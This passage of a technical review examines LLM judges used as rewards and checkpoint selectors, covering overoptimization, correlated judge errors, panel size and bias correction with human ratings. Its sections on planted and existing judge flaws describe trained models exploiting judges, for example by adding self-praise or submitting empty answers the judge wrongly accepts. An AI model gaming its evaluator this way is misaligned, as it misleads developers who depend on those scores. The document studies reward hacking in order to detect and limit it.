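The same shape appeared in preference training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 well. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't prevent the decline. GPT-4's judgments served as the gold score, so the curves show a decline in GPT-4's opinion of the outputs and not necessarily in people's.

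### Flaws that researchers planted

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows exactly which errors a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b.

The clean score came from an LLM judge with a rubric. A second judge checked the answer for one irrelevant feature and set b to 1 if it was present and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one about health. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when both the gap between the reward and the clean score and the share of high-scoring answers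 with the feature had passed a threshold.

The model exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
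| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

Models started exploiting a feature later if it rarely accompanied good answers. This is probably because training reinforces everything in a well-rewarded answer, so a feature that often appears in good answers spreads before its own bonus matters much. Six runs aren't many, but the order held within both sets of prompts.

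A 400-step run on the health prompts would have ended before the model exploited the self-praise bonus, but the model would have begun exploiting the blessing bonus in the first fifth of the run. The same reward formula could therefore look safe or unsafe to someone choosing a checkpoint, depending on which feature is rewarded and how long the run lasts.

Once exploitation began, the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and a model trained on the clean score reached 47.4. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, worse than before training. The models trained with the other two bonuses scored 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above the starting model, so exploitation prevented most of the gain that training on the clean score achieved.

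These runs show the mechanism but not how often it occurs, because a bonus of 0.5 for one feature is a large and unusually simple bias. The clean score is also an LLM's rating.

### Flaws that judges already have

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested flaws that judges already had. The judges had to decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem matched the known result, but some also accepted answers that contained no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 types of such answers and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them. A program that played no part in the reward checked which answers were correct.

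They predicted that a model would first exploit the type with the highest exposure:

exposure = answers per step × how often the model writes this type × how often the judge accepts it.

Each training step had 256 answers. Suppose the model writes one type of bad answer 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. If the model writes a second type only 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is about 1.2. The model should learn the first type sooner, although the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

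Exploitation occurred in 12 of 36 runs, each lasting 300 steps. The first type to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the judge accepted it most often in only six. No type with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. This supports the premise that optimisation leads a model to the judge's errors, but only to errors the model makes often enough for training to reward.

None of the 12 runs on easy problems led the model to exploit the judge. During training, each answer's reward depended on how it compared with seven other answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, most of the others failed, so an empty answer that the judge accepted had about 2.6 times as much influence on the weights.

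The model also rarely wrote such answers without being fine-tuned on them first. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model belonged to any of the 14 types, and three runs from an ordinary starting point showed no exploitation. For the other runs, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on data that included empty answers. These made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples for the main runs and only 3 to 3.8% for six further runs. Exploitation still followed in those six, again starting with the type that had the highest exposure.

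The study used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may find errors that nobody has listed. Developers can still apply its findings before training by sampling the starting model and checking whether it already produces answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

A model can overfit to a judge even when the judge sees the correct answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on school mathematics in which the judge had the correct answers and true performance still collapsed. The collapse coincided with a rise in the gradient norm, which is roughly how strongly the reward was changing the weights. Adding a penalty on this norm during training prevented the collapse and produced a better model. Because the penalty changes the checkpoints themselves,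 it can help even if the developer still chooses among them with the same judge.

### A selection score that is also the reward

*PragReST* is an unusually clear case of using the same judge for training and checkpoint selection, because it describes its selection accuracy as the training reward computed on held-out data. The judge is the original model before any fine-tuning. It compares a final answer with a reference answer it wrote earlier, and passes the answer if its probability of "yes" exceeds its probability of "no" by more than 0.8.

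The 600 selection questions are new to the model, so a late checkpoint would show no gain on them if it had only memorised the expected answers to its training questions.

Testing a model on new questions doesn't reveal whether it has learned to exploit the judge's errors. If training teaches the model to phrase wrong answers in a way that the judge accepts, it can use the same phrasing on questions it has never seen. The judge's scores then rise on both the training questions and the new ones, and the close match between them looks like good generalisation.

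On 100 answers that two of the researchers rated, the judge agreed with them 80% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that it passed 39 of the 48 correct answers (81%) and 11 of the 52 incorrect ones (21%). The table shows how large the effect could be in an invented run that starts from these rates. In this run, training lowers true quality by 4 points and teaches the model to write wrong answers that the judge passes more often.

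| Checkpoint | Truly correct | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 81% | 21% | 63% |
| Late | 66% | 81% | 50% | 70% |

The judge picks the late checkpoint by 7 points. Adding more questions wouldn't correct the bias. The initial check against human ratings wouldn't help either, because it measured the judge's errors on the answers in that sample, and those errors changed during training.

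There is good evidence that *PragReST* didn't end this badly. On three benchmarks with answer keys, the selected checkpoints of the two main models beat the original models by an average of 5.4 and 5.5 points. Short answers, a reference answer for the judge and a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model probably left little room to exploit the judge. But most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning. Over three runs of the larger model, reinforcement learning added 1.4 and 0.9 points on two of the benchmarks and lost 0.3 on the third. The benchmarks show that the selected checkpoints were good, but not that each was the best of its run.

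### Distortion from selection alone

Scores can mislead even if nobody trains on them. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) took search systems from a research competition and used an LLM judge, Umbrela, to reorder the documents each system had found. They then scored the new rankings twice, once with the same judge and once with human ratings, on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1.

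Human ratings of the systems improved after reordering, so the judge's choices were useful, but its scores for the reordered results were not. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ratings. The judge and people disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Reordering involved much stronger selection than picking one checkpoint from a run, because the judge made many choices for every search.

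The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Choosing the version with the highest score inflates that score, and the same happens when choosing among checkpoints.

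The researchers simulated the advantage, but their paper gives two different results. One is about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and the other is about 50 from testing 20. If the versions' scores are normally distributed, these figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, so the simulation was not evidence about its leaderboard. The objection is fair, since the result depends almost entirely on the spread.

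Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary random error. That is true, but a company can benefit from random error if it can submit several copies and publish the best score.

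Arena estimates that the best of 50 versions would score about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. The formula for the winner's curse gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, evenly matched opponents and no ties, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models would score about 14 points too high on average. Ties would lower the second figure somewhat.

Arena also argues that the inflation disappears as new users vote, and that one purpose of the site is to help companies find their best model. It said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes remove the effect of luck, but not an advantage that comes from suiting Arena's voters in particular, because the new voters have similar tastes. Whether that advantage counts as overfitting depends on whose preferences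 the score is supposed to represent.

In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three mixtures in which 0, 30 or 70% of the data came from Chatbot Arena. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9%. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, while Arena points out that Arena-Hard, a static benchmark with an LLM judge, is different from its leaderboard. The flat MMLU scores are weak evidence either way, since training on conversations could make a model better at conversation without teaching it more facts. When someone tunes a data mixture, the judge's win rate can double while other abilities stay the same or decline slightly.

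### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

A stronger judge should leave less to exploit because it makes fewer errors. The runs of Mahmoud and colleagues support this. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the panel rejected 15 to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19 to 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weaker judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits. The medical run with the stronger judge was still improving on HealthBench at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316, compared with a peak of 0.293 for the run with the weaker judge. Selecting by the training judge's score would have kept the last checkpoint, which was the right choice.

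But a judge's overall accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether a model will learn to exploit it during training. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 93.3% accurate with a fine-tuned version that was 97.9% accurate. On hard problems, the model exploited the original judge in one of three runs and the fine-tuned version in all three. Fine-tuning had made the judge better on ordinary answers but more likely to accept some empty ones. Another judge, xVerify, accepted none of the 14 types of empty answer on more than 0.4% of problems, and the model didn't exploit it in any run. A developer should therefore test the judge on both typical answers and those that training might produce.

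A judge can also apply its criteria correctly and still reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical checkpoint from the stronger judge's run with the original model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a 7-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

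The rubric is probably the cause. About 90% of its weight went to including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. Longer answers with more claims could therefore meet more criteria even if some of the claims were false. A better judge wouldn't fix this, because it would apply the same rubric.

### Timing the stop with a held-out judge

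A second judge might show when to stop training if the training judge can't. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the other judge's score falls, that is a sign of overfitting. A constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, so the second judge's absolute scores don't have to be accurate. But its bias must stay roughly constant as the model's answers change.

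The method would have worked in the runs that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini. The panel's score stopped improving mid-run, so the developer could have kept a checkpoint from around then instead of the last one. The method also puts little optimization pressure on the panel, because a medical run of 450 steps with an evaluation every 25 has 18 checkpoints, and choosing one takes just over 4 bits of information.

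The second judge should differ from the training judge in both its model and the question it answers. In the medical run with the stronger judge, a panel given the rubric would have recommended the final checkpoint, while the same panel without the rubric preferred the model from before training. A different model can also share the training judge's errors. One of Wang and colleagues' self-praising models scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the clean score, even though the self-praising model was much worse at following instructions.

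Using three leading models as judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure the gap between the probability it assigns to those answers with the rubric and without it. A shrinking gap means the model has learned to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The signal is therefore useful but imprecise, and each setting had only one run. It also depends on the rubric, so it can't measure anything the rubric leaves out.

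If a judge's scores are used to decide when to stop, they also help select the checkpoint. The judge's score for that checkpoint may therefore be inflated, and it is no longer independent evidence. A developer who uses a second judge to decide when to stop needs a third judge, or people, for the final check.

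## Checking one judge with others

A developer without labels can't test a judge against the right answers, so they usually repeat the comparison with a second judge. The choice looks safer if both pick the same checkpoint, but two judges can agree either because they both recognise quality or because they make the same mistake, and the rate of agreement alone doesn't show which.

Suppose two judges each decide which of two answers is better, and each is right 80% of the time. The table shows what happens as their errors become more alike.

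| Correlation between errors | Judges agree | Shared verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 68% | 94% |
| 0.44 | 82% | 87% |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 80% |

The more similar two judges' errors are, the more often the judges agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. A second judge that makes exactly the same errors as the first adds no information.

Disagreement between judges is easier to interpret than agreement. If two judges disagree on 30% of comparisons, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and at least one judge is wrong at least 15% of the time. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic in a program that works out which accuracies are compatible with the judges' verdicts and raises an alarm if the judges can't all meet a standard the user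 has set. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), 25 comparisons from MT-Bench were enough to prove that at least one grader was no more than 46% accurate on at least one of the three possible verdicts. According to the paper, the method can never detect that judges who agree are wrong.

In the invented run described earlier, a growing bias moved the judge's choice from epoch 4 to epoch 7. A second judge with the same bias would also pick epoch 7, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. If the second judge were unbiased, it would pick epoch 4, and the developer would know that something was wrong but not which judge was right.

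### Repeating the comparison with another provider's judge

Han and Kim, in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this check on 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena. Each battle consisted of a request, two systems' answers and one user's vote, and the votes let Han and Kim see whether the check worked. The battles covered nine systems in 33 pairings. Five judges from three providers compared the answers in both orders, and if a judge's choice changed with the order, it counted as a tie.

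The median τ was 0.67, below the 0.8 the researchers had predicted. The highest τ, 0.89, means the judge ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as people did. The lowest, 0.17, means it matched people on 21 pairs, only three more than expected by chance.

Human votes gave a clear winner in 23 of the 33 pairings. For each judge, the table shows how many of these 23 also had a clear winner according to the judge (a win rate significantly different from 50%), and how often that winner matched the human one.

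| Judge | τ with human ranking | Clear winner, of 23 | Same winner as people | Same result in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 | 89.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 | 78.5% |

Han and Kim tested replication with the cheapest judge from each provider: Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched people's, compared with 90% of the conclusions that two of the judges shared.

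The whole gain of 10 points came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite gained nothing, because both got the same one of the 23 pairings wrong. Combining either of them with Luna gave a conclusion in only 8 of the 23 pairings (35%), of which seven were right. That is much better than Luna's 7 out of 14, but worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. With any of these combinations, a developer without labels would see two judges agreeing and couldn't tell whether combining them had filtered out any mistakes.

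More verdicts wouldn't have made Luna reliable, because its problem was mostly bias, which extra prompts don't remove. With up to 100 verdicts per pairing, Luna failed to reach the human conclusion reliably in 16 of the 23 pairings, while Haiku and Flash-Lite reached it reliably with only 25 verdicts in 22 of them.

Judges from different providers can share a bias. Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's systems about 25 points higher than people did, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 scored them 10 points higher. A developer who used Luna to check Opus for favouritism towards Anthropic's systems would have found that the two agreed.

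The result depends heavily on this one judge, which ran with its reasoning turned off. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though they give a logistical reason. The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to what another set of judges would achieve.

The standard of comparison is also a problem because each battle has only one vote. In battles where all three cheap judges named a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with an expected 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. Errors shared by the judges could explain this gap, but noisy votes would also produce one. For example, if a quarter of voters chose the less popular answer, three perfect judges who always chose the more popular one would all disagree with the voter 25% of the time, while independence would predict 1.6%.

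Han and Kim therefore don't treat the figure as proof that the judges share errors. Over whole pairings, where the noise in single votes averages out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion. The same caution applies to an Arena analysis they cite, in which the human vote matched the verdict of twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time.

### How much a panel is worth

If one extra judge helps only sometimes, a developer could use a panel. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), when GPT-4 was the usual judge. They argued that models from different families would have different biases, including different kinds of self-preference, and that pooling their verdicts would reduce the effect of each bias. Their panel of three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, matched human rankings on Chatbot Arena better than GPT-4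 did (a τ of 0.78 against 0.67) and cost less than a seventh as much.

However, each of the three small judges also beat GPT-4 individually in that test. On one set of factual questions, the panel's kappa with people was 0.763, against 0.749 for Haiku alone and 0.627 for GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725. Much of the panel's lead therefore came from comparing it with a weak single judge.

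How much a panel adds depends on how similar its members' errors are. Suppose n judges score the same answer, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

variance = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, the number of independent ones that would be equally precise:

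m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.44 provide about as much information as two independent judges, because 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise this effective number above 1/r, which is about 2.27 here.

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
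| 32 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.3 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r, the average correlation between judges' errors, for nine judges from seven model families. Three of the tests were on language inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item in these tests had labels from 100 people, and a judge made an error when it disagreed with the majority. On these tests, r was between 0.33 and 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. On RewardBench, r was 0.44.

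Kohli calculated these counts with the same formula, so they don't test it. The panel's accuracy is better evidence. The table compares the accuracy (in per cent) of the majority vote with that of the best single judge and that of a simulated panel whose judges made errors independently, at the same rates as the real ones.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
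| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9.1% of the time on MNLI, whereas independent judges would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. But finding the best judge requires labels, and a panel protects developers without them from the risk of picking the worst judge, which was only 64.4% accurate on MNLI.

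Ambiguous items only partly explain why judges err together. Kohli allowed for ambiguity by simulating easy and hard items separately, which explained only 7 to 14% of the shortfall on MNLI. Human labels also point to other causes, because people's errors overlap less than the judges' do. Ten human labels, put through the same formula, counted as 4 to 6 independent ones.

Using judges from different model families helped little. Judges from the same family had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than judges from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped, even though the weights came from the correct labels.

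*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 judges still counted as only about two votes by this measure. The panel reproduced the split in people's votes about as well as two to four randomly chosen human labels would. Replacing one or two members of a panel of five or seven could improve both its accuracy and its diversity. The useful replacements were often weaker judges that made different errors, but finding them required human labels.

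A panel of judges is sometimes more accurate than its best member. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026), a panel reached 93.1% accuracy on difficult mathematics, compared with 91.7% for the best single judge. On Arena votes, however, a panel of seven reached 61.9%, slightly below the best judge's 62.6%. Some judges were effectively copies and added nothing once the others had voted. Here too, identifying the copies required a small labelled set.

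When choosing a checkpoint, the effective number of judges can still overstate how much a panel helps. The formula assumes that errors average zero, but a shared bias doesn't shrink as the panel grows. If a panel averages its members' win rates, its bias is the average of theirs. Soumik's five judges had length biases from −0.12 to +0.44. These would partly cancel in a panel, leaving a bias of +0.18, which is closer to zero than the worst judge's but further from it than GPT-4o's −0.04. All five judges preferred markdown, so the panel would have a formatting bias of +0.53.

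### What judges share with people

Judges may agree on something other than what people value, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this with 42 judges on answers in Indian languages. Their clearest results come from five of these judges and 1,182 answers, each rated by three people. They calculated the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

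| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two criteria, which the paper treats as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did. If all the scores reflected the same underlying view of quality plus independent noise, judges should have agreed with people about equally well. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation between judges and people should then have been √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.36, but it was 0.21. The judges must therefore have shared something that people didn't. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can verify.

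The paper expresses these differences as angles. It treats each rater's scores as an arrow with one coordinate per answer, equal to the score minus that rater's average. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the two raters' scores, so 0° means the scores follow the same pattern and 90° means they have no linear relation.

To compare judges fairly with people, Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one person's ratings and averaged the other two people's. They then measured how far that person's ratings and each judge's ratings were from the average, as an angle. For linguistic acceptability, the angle was 64° for the person and 75° on average for the judges. For task quality, the angles were 56° and 61°.

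Averaging several judges reduces their individual noise and narrows the angle. For task quality, the average of two judges was closer to the human average than the remaining human rater was. For linguistic acceptability, five judges reached 67.6°, and the estimated limit for an unlimited number of similar judges is 66.5°. Such a panel would be worth slightly less than one more human rater. For hallucinations, the estimated limit was within a degree of the human figure, which is too close to support a firm conclusion from five judges.

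The test needs several human ratings of the same answers, so a developer with no labels can't run it. It also can't show who is right when judges and people differ. The larger set of judges scored medical answers. Each of these had only one pooled human rating, so the researchers couldn't measure how well people agreed.

Low human agreement can make any judge look bad. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges agreed with one another far more than three people did when rating the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Across the criteria, each judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. But with so little human agreement, the average of three ratings is mostly noise, and even a perfect judge's expected correlation with it would be only about 0.5 on comprehensiveness. All three judges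 ranked the three systems in the same order, and a developer would find that kind of replication convincing.

### Screening judges without labels

A developer without labels can still reject some judges, for example by checking whether they contradict themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 13 judges changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, and how many of their preferences would have to change to form a consistent ranking. These measures had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with the judges' results on two labelled benchmarks. When all the answers came from one model, the judges were much less consistent, and even the best ones contradicted themselves in almost a quarter of cases. A developer comparing neighbouring checkpoints is in a similar position, because the answers come from nearly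 the same model.

A less encouraging result comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), in which two small judges each scored 300 answers three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers and the other for 92%, but their correlations with the average score from nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34. Noisy human ratings can't explain the low correlations, because the raters agreed almost perfectly.

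In Han and Kim's study, checking consistency across the two orders did identify Luna as a weak judge, since it had the lowest rate. Among the other four judges, the two that matched people best were the least consistent. One explanation is that Feng and colleagues compared strong and weak models on benchmarks with fairly clear answers, where more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. After the obviously weak judges are removed, consistency may be a poor guide to which judges' preferences resemble people's.

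DeShong, Kannan and colleagues combined several checks in an October study of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). They fine-tuned two small models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples and had five judges score 1,200 answers on seven criteria. Three judges ran locally, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were commercial services.

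The first check was whether the scores were usable. One local judge failed to return 137 of its 8,400 scores, and another gave 671 scores that weren't on the scale. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of the six training conditions, so those scores couldn't be used to compare answers.

Some answers had run on until they hit the length limit, mostly with repeated or invented text. A sensible judge should mark such answers down, so they served as a test of the judges. The average score Claude gave for following instructions fell from 0.96 to 0.27 on these answers. One local judge, Granite-4.2-30B, hardly lowered its relevance score, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated the cut-off answers slightly more complete than the others. A developer can create similar tests by deleting or scrambling part of a checkpoint's answers.

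DeShong and colleagues then compared each local judge with the two commercial ones. A local judge passed on a criterion unless its agreement with the commercial judges was detectably lower than their agreement with each other. Two local judges passed on six of the seven criteria, and Granite-4.2-30B passed on only one. The standard is modest, because the rank correlation between the commercial judges was as low as 0.34 for safety. Judges also pass more easily in small studies, because fewer answers mean wider intervals, which make a difference harder to detect.

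To check for family bias, the researchers compared two judges' scores for models from their own families with those of an unrelated judge. Neither judge showed a clear preference for its own family. Because Claude had written the training data, the researchers also checked for preference leakage. If leakage grew with training, Claude's scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the number of training examples increased. For correctness, the gap by which Claude's scores exceeded GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 0.06 to 0.17 with one student model but shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 with the other. No criterion showed the predicted rise with both student models. This comparison is close to a test of whether leakage favours later checkpoints, and it showed no consistent effect, but each condition had only one training run and GPT-6.1 Sol was an unusual judge to compare with.

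GPT-6.1 Sol flagged hallucinations in 39% of the answers from one fully trained model, while the other judges flagged them in 5 to 20%. The judges' scores can't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol raised false alarms or caught errors that the others missed.

DeShong and colleagues had each answer scored once and on its own, so they didn't test repeatability or order effects. Those checks would catch more faulty judges, but they couldn't show that a judge recognises quality. A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass them all, and a second judge of the same kind would always agree with it. The researchers therefore treat the judge they selected as a candidate for testing against dental experts, who have not yet graded any of the answers.

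## What a small set of human ratings adds

Checks that need no labels can expose a faulty judge, but only human ratings can show whether a judge prefers what people prefer. A developer who can pay for a few hundred ratings could use them to choose the judge, correct its scores, or evaluate the checkpoint it picked. The evaluation needs ratings that weren't used for the other two purposes, because a checkpoint's score tends to be too high on ratings that helped to pick it.

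### Choosing a judge when people disagree

The obvious way to choose a judge is to have people and several candidate judges rate the same answers, then keep the judge that agrees with people most often. The answers should come from the run being evaluated, because judges can differ widely on a single series of texts, as they did in the rice-farming study. A few hundred ratings allow only a rough comparison. Suppose two judges agree with people on 80% and 85% of 200 answers, and exactly one of the two agrees with people on 20% of the answers. The standard error of the difference is then 3.1 points, so a 5-point lead could be luck.

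A more basic problem is that some answers may have no single correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where the rater picks one label, with response-set rating, where the rater marks every reasonable label. In response-set rating, someone who could defend either "helpful" or "unhelpful" marks both.

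Here is an invented example with two checkpoints that each answer 100 prompts.

| How people see the answers | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly helpful | 60 | 50 |
| Could be called either | 0 | 30 |
| Clearly unhelpful | 40 | 20 |

When people have to choose between helpful and unhelpful, they label the 30 borderline answers unhelpful. Judge E also classifies those 30 as borderline and agrees with people on the rest, but it labels the 30 helpful when it has to choose. Judge F classifies them as clearly unhelpful. On forced choices, judge F agrees with people on all 200 answers and judge E on 170, or 85%.

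If the developer wants to know how many answers a reasonable user could find helpful, the true figures are 60 for checkpoint 1 and 80 for checkpoint 2. Judge E's scores match these figures. Judge F's scores are 60 and 50, so a developer who relied on them would wrongly choose checkpoint 1, with a regret of 20 points. A developer who wanted to count only clearly helpful answers would be right to use judge F. Developers can't tell from forced-choice ratings which judge to use, because the ratings don't record which answers were borderline.

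Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings led to results up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported a figure of 34% from an experiment with five judges rating toxicity.

These are worst cases, and they depend on how often a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The researchers had to assume this rate because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. They varied it over the wide range they had measured in the judges, which was 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. They tested how well judges filter content and estimate how common a property is, but did not test how well judges rank checkpoints.

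The developer can fix this with little effort by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or by asking raters for every reasonable label. If forced-choice ratings already exist, the developer can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings for about 100 items. In these experiments, that worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

Developers can also put rated answers into the judge's prompt as examples, but the mix of examples matters. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that were mostly acceptances raised a judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, while an equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. Each result came from one set of examples per dataset. The leniency affects every checkpoint, but it could still hide differences between them if the judge starts accepting bad answers it used to reject. Training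 the judge on human ratings takes far more data. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues improved four small judges on all three criteria they tested in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (2026), using 9,615 chatbot answers, each rated by three people.

### Correcting the judge's lead

A judge that agrees with people most of the time can still be badly biased. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with an agreement rate of r can be wrong about a model's average score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, agreement therefore guarantees the right order only for models whose average scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 10 percentage points at 95% agreement.

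Human ratings can remove this bias without covering every prompt. For a prompt x, let j(x) be the judge's score for checkpoint A's answer minus its score for checkpoint B's, and let h(x) be the same difference in human ratings. The judge scores N prompts alone, and both the judge and people score another n. The corrected lead of A over B is

D = (1/N) Σ j(x) + (1/n) Σ [h(x) − j(x)].

The first average is the judge's estimate of the lead. The second estimates the gap between the human difference and the judge's, and adding it corrects the first. The expected value of D is E[j] + E[h] − E[j], which equals E[h], the human difference. The judge's bias cancels whatever its cause, as long as the n prompts are a random sample from the same collection. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

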